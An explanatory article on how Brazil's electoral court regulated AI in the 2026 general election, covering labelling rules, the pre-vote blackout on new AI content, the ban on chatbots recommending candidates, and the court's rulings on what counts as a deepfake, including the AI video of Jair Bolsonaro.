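# Brazil's limits on AI content in the October 2026 election

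## What is Brazil's election court, and what did it decide about AI in 2026?

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) is the country's highest election court. It organises national votes, writes the detailed rules for them and judges the resulting disputes. In October 2026 Brazil held its first general election under TSE rules on artificial intelligence. The rules cover campaign material made with AI, chatbots' answers about candidates, and the duties of online platforms, which under Brazilian law include social networks, messaging services, search engines and AI services. The court adopted these rules in two stages, in February 2024 and March 2026. On 1 September 2026, during the campaign, it also settled what counts as a "deepfake" in a case about an AI-generated video of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

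### The court and its judges

The Constitution requires the TSE to have at least seven judges, most of whom come from other courts. The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's constitutional court, elects three from among its own justices, and the Superior Court of Justice, which has the last word on the meaning of federal statutes, elects two. The president of the Republic appoints two lawyers from names put forward by the Supreme Federal Court. Judges serve two-year terms, with no more than two in a row, so the bench can change during an election year, as it did in 2026. Justice Cármen Lúcia presided over the court in March, when it approved its newest AI rules. By September, Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, the vice-president in March, had become president, and Justice André Mendonça was his deputy. *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is* (Ribeiro, 2026) describes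 Mendonça proposing a legal test for AI in campaigns.

Brazil has 27 regional electoral courts below the TSE, one for each state and one for the Federal District, and local electoral judges below those. Complaints about the presidential race go straight to the TSE, while complaints about candidates for governor, senator or deputy start in the regional courts, and the TSE hears appeals.

The TSE organises elections by keeping the voter register, running the electronic voting machines, adding up the votes and certifying the winners. It also makes rules, issuing resolutions that fill in the detail that statutes leave open. As a court, it hears cases such as the representation (*representação*), a fast action that candidates, parties and prosecutors use against unlawful campaign advertising. Its caseload is large in a presidential year. On the eve of the 2026 runoff, Ramalho (2026), in *TSE dá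 a Lula mais vitórias que derrotas na campanha contra Flávio*, counted 313 wins and 182 losses at the TSE for President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Those disputes went well beyond AI and included failed complaints by his opponent about an ally's online channel and about the use of government resources in the campaign.

In Brazil, the judges who wrote the AI rules also interpreted them and decided whether a candidate had broken them. Many other democracies have a commission run the vote and leave disputes to the ordinary courts.

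### The 2026 election

Brazilians voted for president, governors, senators, and federal, state and district deputies. Under the statutory calendar, parties chose their candidates at conventions between 20 July and 5 August and registered them by 15 August. Campaigning could legally begin on 16 August. The first round was on 4 October and the runoff on 25 October.

The start date matters because most of the AI rules apply to *propaganda eleitoral* (electoral propaganda), which means campaign advertising, or material meant to win or lose votes for a candidate. The term doesn't imply deceit. Before 16 August, politicians may announce an intention to run, praise their own record and argue about policy, as long as they do not ask for votes outright. The court counts phrases that amount to "vote for me" as asking outright. The advertising rules don't cover messages sent privately or to a closed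 group whose members have agreed to receive them. Parties' internal nomination contests have separate, lighter rules. The distinction between advertising and other political speech became important in September, when the court held that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral propaganda, as Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) reported.

The presidential race was mainly between Lula of the Workers' Party, whose running mate was Geraldo Alckmin, and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro of the Liberal Party, a son of Jair Bolsonaro. Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round with about 47 percent to Lula's 45, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026), but a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win outright, and he lost the runoff by 48.22 percent to 51.78. Santos (2026), in *Lula Leads Split Brazil, 99.9% Counted*,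 put the gap at about 4.4 million votes.

On the day of the runoff, Cristiano Zanin, a justice of the Supreme Federal Court, extended voting in places where the machines were still open. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) described a last-minute two-hour extension and chaos at some polling places. Flávio Bolsonaro, who lost, rejected the result and said he would ask the courts to annul the election because the extension had treated voters unequally, according to Senado Notícias' *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação* (2026). His complaint did not concern AI, but it added to an existing argument about how much judges had shaped the election. Terra's *Prorrogação da votação é ápice de eleição marcada por protagonismo de TSE* (2026) called the extension the high point of an election in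 which the TSE and the Supreme Federal Court had played leading parts.

In early December the TSE approved the vote totals and the accounts of Lula's campaign (Diario de Pernambuco, *TSE aprova contas da campanha eleitoral da chapa de Lula e Alckmin*, 2026). Approval of the accounts allows the ceremony that formally certifies the winners to go ahead. As of 4 December, the ceremony was expected on 10 December, but the court had not confirmed the date (Diario de Pernambuco, *TSE forma maioria para aprovar prestação de contas de Lula e Alckmin*, 2026). Lula's new term begins on 5 January 2027.

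### Where the power to make rules comes from

The judges of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) cited three provisions at the head of the March rules, *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Article 23, IX of the 1965 Electoral Code lets the TSE issue the instructions it thinks suitable for carrying out the Code. Article 57-J, which Congress added in 2017 to the general statute on elections (Law 9.504 of 1997), directs the TSE to regulate the statute's provisions on internet campaigning in line with the technology that exists at each election. Article 105 of the same law requires the court to hear the parties in public and issue its instructions by 5 March of the election year.

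Under article 105, the instructions must also stay regulatory in character and may not restrict rights or create penalties that the statute does not contain. Nunes Marques was the rapporteur for the March rules, which means he prepared the text and voted on it first. In his vote, he quoted the article's deadline and the power to issue "all the necessary instructions", but replaced the limits on that power with an ellipsis.

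The case against the AI rules is that the court banned conduct that Congress had not. No Brazilian statute forbids a candidate to post a clearly labelled AI video two days before a vote, or a chatbot to suggest a candidate to a user who asks for one. The Constitution reserves electoral law to the federal legislature and says that only a law can oblige a person to do something or refrain from it. The Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024, but it has not become law. On this argument, the court is legislating, whatever it calls the document, and no elected politician has voted on the bans.

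Defenders of the rules argue that Congress gave the TSE the job of keeping up with technology in article 57-J, knowing that campaign tools would change faster than the law. Some of the conduct was also already punishable under the Electoral Code, which penalizes people who spread false claims about parties and candidates in campaign advertising and applies the same penalties to those who produce, offer or sell false videos about them. A duty to label AI material can be seen as applying old duties to a new tool. Timing matters too, because under article 16 of the Constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of the law taking effect. To be sure of binding the 2026 vote, Congress would have had to act by early October 2025, while the court could still act in March 2026.

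They can also point to a Supreme Federal Court precedent. On 20 October 2022, ten days before that year's presidential runoff, the TSE adopted a resolution that let it order platforms to remove false claims about the electoral process within two hours, and extend an order to identical copies without a new case. Augusto Aras, then prosecutor-general, asked the Supreme Federal Court to strike it down, arguing that the TSE had created prohibitions and penalties that only Congress could create. Within days, the justices refused to suspend the resolution, and they upheld it in December 2023. The majority held that the TSE had stayed within its rule-making power and its authority to police campaign advertising.

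It is debatable how far that precedent extends. It concerned false statements about the vote itself, which few people defend as protected speech. The labelling and takedown duties closely resemble what the justices approved. The blackout bans new AI material showing candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it. This goes further than the precedent because it covers even truthful, properly labelled material. The chatbot rule also goes further, because it governs answers that users have asked for. For both rules, the court relies heavily on a generous reading of article 57-J.

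Constitutional challenges go to the Supreme Federal Court, which supplies three of the TSE's seven judges. A long-standing rule of the Supreme Federal Court allows justices who took part in a TSE decision to sit when the constitutional question comes up. They can change their position, but up to three of the justices hearing a challenge may already have voted for the measure.

### From the 2019 resolution to the September ruling

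The AI rules are part of the TSE's standing resolution on campaign advertising, Resolution 23.610 of 18 December 2019 (the propaganda resolution), which the court amends before each election. The original resolution did not require labels on AI content or ban deepfakes. Resolution 23.732 of February 2024 (the 2024 amendment), which Cármen Lúcia drafted as rapporteur, added both rules in time for that October's municipal elections.

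Work on the 2026 version began on 15 December 2025, when Cármen Lúcia, by then the court's president, put Nunes Marques in charge of revising the election resolutions. A working group drew on the court's departments, including its programme against disinformation, and on the official who deals with the national data protection authority. The regional courts sent suggestions. The TSE presented a draft at a public hearing on 4 February 2026 and took further comments online. It also held a separate hearing for Indigenous peoples in Belém, the first of its kind. The propaganda resolution drew 326 contributions, the second most of any resolution under revision, and Nunes Marques told his colleagues that the final text included some of the proposals.

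The court unanimously approved Resolution 23.755 (the March 2026 amendment) on 2 March, three days before the deadline, after Cármen Lúcia asked for objections and heard none. As usual, the bench had three members from the Supreme Federal Court (Cármen Lúcia, Nunes Marques and Mendonça), two from the Superior Court of Justice (Antonio Carlos Ferreira and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva), and two lawyers (Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha). The resolution took effect on publication.

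Nunes Marques's vote is the best guide to the court's intentions. He denied that the amendment was a package of threats and punishments meant to dampen the contest. He wanted more freedom for campaigning in what he called the "real world", because he said such activity is immune to algorithms and to the manipulation common online. The amendment lets campaigners hand out leaflets in streets, squares and parks, and protects spontaneous political expression in universities and schools before the campaign starts. He wanted firm limits on digital campaigning, and he singled out three. The first is the blackout, which he justified as a way to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election. The second makes platforms share liability if they fail to take down AI material that breaks the rules. The third bans AI services from recommending candidates, even to users who ask,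 so that algorithms do not interfere in how people decide their vote.

The TSE defined deepfakes later, in a case over a campaign video. At its convention on 25 July, the Liberal Party showed an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son's campaign. Bolsonaro himself was under house arrest and barred from public communication. Lula's coalition took the matter to the TSE. Brasil de Fato's *TSE discute limites para uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições* (2026) reports that the judges met on 18 August to discuss limits on AI, focusing on the video. Mendonça proposed his test a week later. On 1 September, a majority sided with Nunes Marques and ruled that content must be realistic to count as a deepfake, according to Correio do Povo's *TSE define três critérios para definir o que é deepfake ilícito*. The court then voted four to three not to fine anyone over the video.

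### What was new in September, and what was not

The March amendment already contained in full both the blackout around the vote and the ban on chatbots recommending candidates, and the requirement to label AI campaign material was older still. In English-language coverage on 1 September, *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described all three as "proposed rules" and, citing Reuters, reported that the court was expected to rule on broader restrictions that day. The article mentioned that Brazil had introduced AI rules before the 2024 municipal elections, but it left out the March amendment.

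The rules were public from the start. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026), published by the public news agency Agência Brasil the morning after the vote, reported the blackout and the chatbot ban near the top. On 26 August, *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote* (Mann, 2026) listed the deepfake ban, labels, blackout and platform duties as measures the court had already adopted.

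| Measure | When the TSE adopted it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made campaign material | February 2024 | Amendment to the propaganda resolution |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaigns | February 2024 | Amendment to the propaganda resolution |
| Blackout around the vote | 2 March 2026 | Amendment to the propaganda resolution |
| Ban on chatbots recommending candidates | 2 March 2026 | Amendment to the propaganda resolution |
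| Platforms' plans for complying with the rules | 2 March 2026 | Amendment to the propaganda resolution |
| Power to make the accused prove that AI content is lawful | 2 March 2026 | Amendment to the propaganda resolution |
| Definition of a deepfake | 1 September 2026 | Ruling in a case |

Mistaking the September ruling for a new regulation is understandable, because the Brazilian press also spoke of "rules". On the morning of the session, Meio News' *TSE começa a julgar nesta terça ação que vai definir regras* announced a court action that would define the rules on deepfakes. That is a fair description of a ruling that later cases will follow, but in translation it reads like the adoption of a regulation. A resolution binds parties and platforms from the day it is published. In the September ruling, the judges left the text of the propaganda resolution unchanged and said how they would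 interpret one word in it.

Nothing in September's coverage suggests that the court adopted a further AI rule that month. The 5 March deadline alone doesn't exclude one, since the TSE issued its 2022 disinformation resolution in October. The strongest hint of one is in *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação* (Yuge, 2026), published on 18 September, which reported that the court had updated its AI rules. But every measure in the article is older. The blackout, the platforms' compliance plans and the change to the burden of proof date from March, and the labels and the deepfake ban date from 2024. The ban on paying people to post political content dates from 2021, and the March amendment reworded it to cover competitions and prizes. Two weeks before that article, *Eleições 2026* (Peixoto, 2026) correctly described the court as entering the election with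 specific AI rules already in place.

Reuters reported on 1 September that Brazil was racing to rein in AI weeks before the election. That is a fair description of the court's work in August, though the rules had been set six months earlier. The deepfake ban had been in the propaganda resolution since 2024, but the judges still disagreed about what it covered, and only the convention video made them settle the matter. They reached an answer 38 days after the convention, when candidates had been campaigning for more than two weeks and the first round was 33 days away.

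## When must AI-made campaign material be labelled, and when is it banned even with a label?

Under Article 9-B of the propaganda resolution, candidates may use AI for most of the campaign as long as they disclose it. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) introduced this disclosure duty. Paragraph 3-A of the article sets out a blackout period during which a label is not enough.

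### What triggers the duty to label

Campaigns must label advertising that uses AI to create, replace, omit, merge, overlay or change the speed of images or sounds. In March 2026 the court extended the rule to "equivalent technology", which makes it harder for a campaign to avoid labelling by arguing that its software isn't AI. The rule covers every advertising medium. The person responsible for the advertisement must label it, not the designer or the software company.

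The labelling duty applies even if nobody could mistake the material for a real recording. A campaign that uses AI to draw its candidate as a superhero has to label the drawing. But the deepfake ban covers only realistic content.

Article 9-B refers to images and sounds, so a speech that a chatbot drafts and a candidate reads aloud seems to need no label. The TSE's advice to campaigns was broader. The newspaper O Popular reported that the court recommended a visible, prominent and easily understood notice on material that AI had created or significantly modified, and listed text among the formats covered. Article 9-B does not include the word "significantly". It covers every AI change to images or sounds, apart from particular kinds of edit that it exempts, so even a small change needs a label unless it fits an exemption.

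Labelling can also be compulsory before the campaign begins. Article 3-C, also from the 2024 amendment, applies articles 9-B and 9-C (the article with the deepfake ban) to political and electoral content outside the campaign period, as far as they fit. On 14 August 2026, two days before campaigning could legally start, the TSE (2026) unanimously upheld an injunction that Mendonça had granted in part, in a dispute over the line between political criticism and factual accusation. The court cited the resolution's rules on AI transparency, among other provisions. However, the September ruling tied the deepfake ban to electoral propaganda, so it is somewhat unclear how much of article 3-C's extension still applies.

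The rules are less clear for ordinary supporters. Under article 27 of the propaganda resolution, courts may limit an identifiable voter's online speech only if it offends the honour or image of a candidate or party, or spreads claims the voter knows to be false. A voter who posts a flattering, harmless AI picture of a candidate without a label does neither. But if the post counts as electoral propaganda, the voter is arguably responsible for it and so required to include a notice under article 9-B.

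### What the notice must contain

The notice must state that the content was fabricated or manipulated, and which technology was used. It must be explicit, prominent and accessible. The court did not prescribe wording, type size or duration, or explain whether "artificial intelligence" is enough to describe the technology or whether the campaign must name the product. In a summary for journalists, the federal prosecution service (MPF) described the duty only as identifying the material as "synthetic content". A campaign that used only those two words would leave out the technology.

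The position of the notice depends on the format:

| Material | Where the notice goes |
|---|---|
| Audio | At the start |
| Still images | In a label or watermark on the image, and in the audio description |
| Video | At the start, in a label or watermark, and in the audio description |
| Print | On each page or side of material that uses AI content |

Audio description is a spoken account of an image for blind people. Video needs both an opening notice and a watermark. Having both is useful because people often share only part of a clip, and a watermark can remain when they cut off the beginning. For print, it is unclear whether the notice must go on every page or only on pages with AI content. The regional electoral court of Mato Grosso (TRE-MT) told trainees to put it on every page, in slides on the 2024 text.

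Under paragraph 3 of article 9-B, chatbots and avatars that a campaign uses to talk to voters need the same notice, and they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A party can therefore run a labelled assistant that explains its programme, perhaps with a cartoon character as its face, but not one that answers in the first person as the candidate, even if every reply is labelled.

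### Edits that need no label

Article 9-B lets campaigns use AI without labelling it in three cases. They may use it to improve the quality of an image or sound, to make logos, visual-identity graphics and vignettes (the short clips that introduce a campaign programme), and for customary campaign marketing techniques. The court's example of such a technique is a montage in which candidates and supporters appear to have posed for a single photograph.

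TRE-MT's slides gave removing noise, adjusting focus and correcting the light as examples of quality improvements. The court told trainees that two other common edits, "de-aging" (making a person look younger) and "makeover" effects (making a person more attractive), are not exempt. The distinction seems to be between repairing a recording and changing the person in it. This is a sensible reading of the exemption, but training slides do not bind judges.

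The exemption for customary techniques is harder to apply. TRE-MT counted a false background behind a speaker as an ordinary montage that needs no notice. Elsewhere in the same slides, it described changing a studio recording into an outdoor scene as overlaying images with AI, which is lawful but normally needs a notice. A viewer might not be able to tell the two apart. The exemption could also grow without any change to the resolution, because an AI technique becomes easier to call customary as campaigns use it more often.

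### The declaration to platforms and the official guidance

Platforms that sell boosting for political content must offer a specific field where advertisers declare the use of AI. The March amendment introduced this duty in paragraph 5 of article 9-B. Filling in the field does not replace the notice on the advertisement itself. Paragraph 5 does not require platforms to check the declaration or show it to users, and it doesn't apply to posts that nobody pays to boost. Since 2024, platforms have also had to keep archives of political advertisements that record each one's content, cost, payer and audience. They don't have to record AI use, so voters and researchers can't count on finding it there.

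The field gives a judge or platform a record of what the advertiser claimed. An advertiser who leaves it blank and is later shown to have used AI can't easily blame an oversight by the design team. The TSE's training site has a guide for campaigns, written by Meta, to AI on Facebook and Instagram in the 2026 elections. Meta warned that updates to its services could change the information.

On 3 August, TSE president Nunes Marques signed an agreement on good practice with the Attorney General's Office (Advocacia-Geral da União, or AGU), which represents the federal government in legal matters (TSE, 2026). Maffi (2026) reported in *TSE define regras para uso de IA nas eleições* that the partnership was to include a booklet for public bodies, parties, candidates and platforms. Maffi expected the booklet to contain practical advice, including on the need to label AI content, and warnings about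 organised groups that use AI to attack democratic institutions.

The new booklet was expected to build on one the AGU produced in the first half of the year. In the earlier booklet, the AGU advised against using any deepfakes of candidates or officials and noted that the ban also covers dead and fictional people. This was safe advice in August, when the judges still disagreed about what a deepfake was. It gives campaigns less guidance on what they may do with cartoons, photo montages and AI voice-overs, where they need to know whether to add a label.

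### What labels do to belief and sharing

Research on AI labels gives some support to the court's view that disclosure is useful but not always enough. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI-generated images. They compared labels explaining how an image was made with labels warning that it could mislead. All the labels reduced belief in the claim accompanying the image, but those that only disclosed the use of AI tended to have little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with the post. The notice in article 9-B is of this kind because it discloses how a campaign made the material, but not whether the message is true.

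Labels had even less effect on written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Over 90% of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the messages were, how accurate people judged them to be or how willing people were to share them.

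Labels may matter most when people would otherwise treat an image as evidence that something happened, which would reconcile these findings. An argument in a campaign video can persuade people even when they know that AI produced the video. Neither study tested candidate videos on Brazilian voters, and survey participants probably notice labels more often than people scrolling on a phone do.

### What the blackout bans

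During the blackout, nobody may publish, republish or pay to boost new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure.

Paragraph 3-A covers publication in general, not just on social media, and doesn't specify who the publisher must be. Read literally, it also prohibits a supporter from reposting a new AI clip of a candidate on a public profile. It doesn't cover private messages or closed groups, which are also outside the advertising rules generally. When the court approved the rule, Richter described it more narrowly, as a ban on posting modified content on social media, and said the package applied to candidates and parties.

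The March amendment does not define "public figure" (*pessoa pública*). The term presumably includes former presidents, ministers and judges, and it may include singers and footballers who support a candidate. It is broad because a false statement by a celebrity or an election judge could affect a vote as much as one by a candidate.

The rapporteur, Nunes Marques, also explained the rule in slightly different terms from its text. Paragraph 3-A covers AI content that *uses* a person's image, voice or statements, but in his vote he described content that *modifies* them. If a campaign puts a genuine photograph of its candidate on an AI-generated background, the new picture uses the candidate's image without modifying it. It therefore falls under the rule as written, but arguably not under the rule as he explained it.

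The blackout may also cover minor edits. The court exempted sharper sound, logos and customary montages from the duty to label, but did not extend those exemptions to the blackout. On a strict reading, the ban could stop a campaign from posting a candidate's photograph after using AI to correct the light. A judge could avoid that result by holding that such a photograph is not "synthetic content". That would fit the aim of the rule better, but campaigns had no guarantee that a judge would do so.

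The least settled word in the rule is "new". The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral did not define it in the resolution, and the rapporteur did not explain it in his vote. It most naturally means content that nobody had published before the blackout began. On this reading, a labelled AI video from the previous week can stay online and supporters can keep sharing it, but if a video first appears during the blackout, both posting and reposting it are unlawful. This reading makes the most sense of the ban on republishing, because a repost is never the content's first appearance.

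A campaign could still evade the blackout by publishing dozens of AI videos just before it starts and letting supporters circulate them until polling day. It could also cut an old video into new clips, add a new caption, or move it to another platform. The clips are banned if "new" means a new file, but probably not if it means new substance. A rule meant to prevent last-minute surprises should depend on whether voters could already have seen the message, but the court did not put that test in the resolution.

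A separate 2024 rule still limits older AI content, because it bans all paid boosting of campaign advertising online from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with the AI blackout in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a note for the free-expression organisation ARTIGO 19 and the research groups Aláfia Lab and IRIS. They treated both as limits on "digital *boca de urna*", after the Brazilian term for campaigning at the polls on election day. For boosted AI content, the blackout adds only one day to the 2024 ban. It mainly affects unpaid posts, which were previously lawful with a label.

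### The hours in October

Polling stations across Brazil are open from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Brasília time, and both 2026 votes took place on a Sunday. The blackout ends 24 hours after voting closes, so the only disagreement is whether its first 72 hours are counted back from the opening or the close of the polls.

| Vote | Start, counting from the close | Start, counting from the opening | Scheduled end |
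|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Thursday 1 October, 5 p.m. | Thursday 1 October, 8 a.m. | Monday 5 October, 5 p.m. |
| 25 October | Thursday 22 October, 5 p.m. | Thursday 22 October, 8 a.m. | Monday 26 October, 5 p.m. |

The blackout lasts 96 hours if the 72 hours before the vote are counted back from the close of voting, and 105 if they are counted back from the 8 a.m. start. The resolution's wording favours the shorter count, because paragraph 3-A measures both the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after from *o término do pleito*, the end of the vote. O Popular (2026) read it that way in its August guide. In his judicial vote, however, Nunes Marques wrote of 72 hours before the vote and 24 hours after it, without mentioning the close, and Boselli and colleagues described a period from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after its end. Both descriptions are compatible with counting from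 8 a.m., and neither the resolution nor the judicial vote gives a clock time. The resolution's wording is the best guide to the court's count, but the safe course for a campaign was to stop posting new AI material by 8 a.m. on the Thursday.

Where voting on 25 October was extended by two hours, polls closed at 7 p.m., so the blackout would have lasted until 7 p.m. on the Monday. If the start were adjusted in the same way, it would move retroactively from 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. on the Thursday, and a post that was unlawful at 6 p.m. that day would become lawful because of a decision made on polling day. It makes more sense to set the start by the scheduled closing time, even if voting is extended.

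With either start, campaigns had nearly 17 days between the two blackouts in which they could again publish new AI material with a label.

### Why the court banned labelled material

Nunes Marques cited no study or example to support his point about late surprises, but he was presumably concerned about the time left to respond. A false video released on the Tuesday before the vote leaves several days for its target to reply, journalists to check it and a judge to order its removal, while one released on Saturday night may leave no time for any of this.

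This explains a ban on deception, but not why the court would also ban openly labelled AI content. In July, an interviewee in Correio Braziliense (2026) called the blackout a "window of silence" and argued that, in the final days, even a label is not enough to neutralise the risk of manipulation. The experiments on labels lend this some support, since disclosing AI use does little to stop people from engaging with a post. A flat ban also means that platforms and judges don't have to decide, hours before the vote, whether a label was prominent enough.

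The interviewee also mentioned AI content that simulates fraud in the voting system or invents statements by public authorities. This helps explain why the ban continues after the polls close. While officials are announcing results, a fake video of a judge admitting to fraud could persuade people to reject the outcome, even though it's too late to change anyone's vote.

Boselli and colleagues presumed that the court had a case from Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's 2025 legislative election, an AI-generated video appeared to show former Argentine president Mauricio Macri announcing that Silvia Lospennato, a candidate from his party, had withdrawn, and asking people to vote for her opponent, Manuel Adorni. Lospennato was still running. Adorni came first and Lospennato third, but that alone does not show that the video changed the result.

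The Macri video is a good example of the timing problem, but a weak argument for banning labelled content. To harm a candidate, it realistically imitated a real person and falsely claimed that the candidate had withdrawn. In Brazil, it would have broken the rules against false campaign content and deepfakes on any day of the campaign. An opening notice that AI had made it would have made it much less effective. In such a case, the blackout allows faster removal, because a judge only needs to establish that the video is new, shows a public figure and comes from AI, without investigating whether the withdrawal is real.

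### Does the blackout repeat the deepfake ban?

In March, Boselli and colleagues questioned whether the blackout banned anything that was not already unlawful. The deepfake rule in article 9-C applies all year and protects the image and voice of any person, living, dead or fictional, while the blackout covers only candidates and public figures. On a strict reading of article 9-C, they wrote, the new rule could be just a subtype of the old one. They thought the court had probably wanted to ban all synthetic content around the vote as a precaution, even if it was lawful and labelled, but that the wording left this in doubt.

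The court could point to several differences between the blackout and Article 9-C's deepfake ban. The deepfake ban applies only to audio, video or a combination of the two, while the blackout also covers still pictures, such as an AI-generated photograph of a candidate visiting a flooded town. The deepfake ban also requires that someone use the content to harm or favour a candidacy, which the blackout does not. Paragraph 3-A applies "even if labelled", and these words would have little purpose if the court had meant to ban only deepfakes, because a label never makes a deepfake lawful.

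The September ruling strengthened this answer by narrowing the definition of a deepfake, which left more material that the blackout bans but the deepfake ban does not. When Boselli and colleagues wrote their note, judges could still read the deepfake ban as covering every artificial video of a person, which would have made it overlap heavily with the blackout. The court then required a deepfake to be realistic, which excluded obvious cartoons and caricatures. A campaign could publish a labelled AI cartoon of its opponent in September, provided it broke no other rule, but the blackout barred it from publishing a new one on the Friday before the vote.

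It also made the blackout harder to justify. The cartoon deceives nobody, and its author could legally post the same picture on the same day if it were drawn by hand instead of made with AI. Defenders can answer that exceptions for satire would bring back the arguments over realism and intent that the court wanted to avoid in the last three days. This is a reasonable defence of a short ban, though the ban will also block some harmless political speech.

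### How the blackout was enforced

Content that breaks the blackout is subject to immediate removal, either by the platform on its own initiative or on a judge's order. The March amendment introduced this by adding paragraph 3-A to the removal rule, which already covered unlabelled material and campaign chatbots. The person responsible may also face an inquiry under article 9-C, and the penalties can include losing a candidacy or elected office.

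It is unclear how strictly platforms and judges applied the ban on the weekends of 4 and 25 October. Court decisions could show only part of the enforcement, because there is no judgment when a platform removes a post on its own initiative. It is also hard to tell whether posts that stayed up broke the ban. That would require showing when the content first appeared and that AI had produced or altered it, and then deciding what "new" means, which the court had left open.

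## What counts as a deepfake, and why was the AI video of Jair Bolsonaro not punished?

The blackout covers a few days around each vote, but the deepfake ban, in paragraph 1 of article 9-C, runs for the whole campaign. That paragraph doesn't mention realism, so until the ruling of 1 September 2026 it was unclear whether an obvious cartoon could count as a deepfake. The judges also decided in that case that the ban did not apply to the AI video of Jair Bolsonaro, for reasons that had little to do with its realism.

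### The wording of the ban

Article 9-C bans the use of fabricated or manipulated content in electoral propaganda to spread claims that are demonstrably false or out of context, if this could damage the balance of the election or the integrity of the process. Paragraph 1 also bans synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice in order to harm or favour a candidacy, even if the message is true.

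The ban applies even if the person has agreed to the imitation, as Correio Braziliense (2026) pointed out in August. Consent usually decides whether an advertiser may use somebody's face or voice, but it is irrelevant here, presumably because the rule protects voters. Read literally, the paragraph even stops candidates from publishing clones of their own voices. This is hard on a candidate who has lost the ability to speak. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives through an AI model of her former voice. A Brazilian candidate who did the same in a campaign video would depend on a judge not applying the rule literally.

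The paragraph also covers dead and fictional people. A dead politician cannot object to an invented endorsement, and the heirs might allow one. The word "fictional" extends the rule well beyond impersonation. If a campaign generates a video of a nonexistent nurse praising the governor's hospitals, it has created the image and voice of a fictional person, even though it has not stolen anyone's identity.

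On a broad reading, any artificial person in a campaign video or recording is a deepfake, however crude, if the aim is to help or hurt a candidate. The text supports this reading because it describes the banned content in detail, puts "deep fake" in brackets after the description, and doesn't require the content to look real or fool anyone. The article's opening rule does require potential harm, so the court could have added a similar condition here if it had wanted one.

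On a narrow reading, a deepfake is only something voters could take for a genuine recording. This reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word and fits better with article 9-B, which lets campaigns publish labelled AI images and sounds. If every artificial person were a deepfake, a party could legally hire an illustrator to animate its opponent as a puppet but could not use AI to do the same, and article 9-B would permit little more than landscapes, objects and still pictures.

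*Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, an article by the election law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes, attributed part of the difficulty to changes in the technology. A typical deepfake used to start from a real video, in which software replaced a face or a voice. Generative AI can produce the same result without an original video. The article argued that the resolution's division between deepfakes and other AI content had become inadequate and treated similar situations inconsistently. For example, under the resolution, a campaign may publish a realistic still picture of the invented nurse with a label, but a realistic video of her is unlawful even with a label.

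### The Fortaleza ruling of May 2026

Less than four months before the September ruling, the TSE came close to adopting the broad reading in a case from the 2024 municipal elections. Evandro Leitão, the Workers' Party candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, had posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. A local judge fined him 15,000 reais, and the regional court of Ceará cancelled the fine. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the TSE, deciding alone, restored it. On 8 May 2026 the full court unanimously upheld his decision in the TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026).

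Leitão's lawyers had asked for the narrow reading. They called the video an obvious, crudely edited joke and argued that the rule targeted subtle manipulation that voters would miss. They cited a Supreme Federal Court precedent that protects satire and exaggeration. They said the regional courts had already settled on requiring verisimilitude, or a resemblance to reality. They also argued that paragraph 1 applies only where the opening rule of article 9-C does, so a video that spreads no harmful falsehood breaks neither.

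The judges held that the ban is "objective," meaning that falsifying content for electoral purposes breaks it, even without proof that the video could mislead voters. Villas Bôas Cueva, whose reasons the others adopted, did not examine how lifelike the four celebrities were. He cited two earlier decisions by individual judges, including one from 2025 in which André Mendonça upheld a fine over a fake Donald Trump endorsement of a local candidate.

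Kassio Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Antonio Carlos Ferreira took part in the unanimous May decision. In September, these three and one new colleague formed the majority that declined to act over the Bolsonaro video.

### The avatar at the convention

Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, could not campaign for his son in person. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that he was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. He was confined to his home under an order that barred him from public communication. On 25 July, delegates at the Liberal Party's convention in São Paulo instead watched an AI-generated video of him with a synthetic copy of his voice.

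In the video, the simulated Bolsonaro says he is "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and that no prison will silence the feeling of hope. He then asks supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms" as their candidate for president (TVT News, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro*, 2026). Stanciuc reported that the avatar also told viewers it was a simulation. The party streamed the convention on YouTube.

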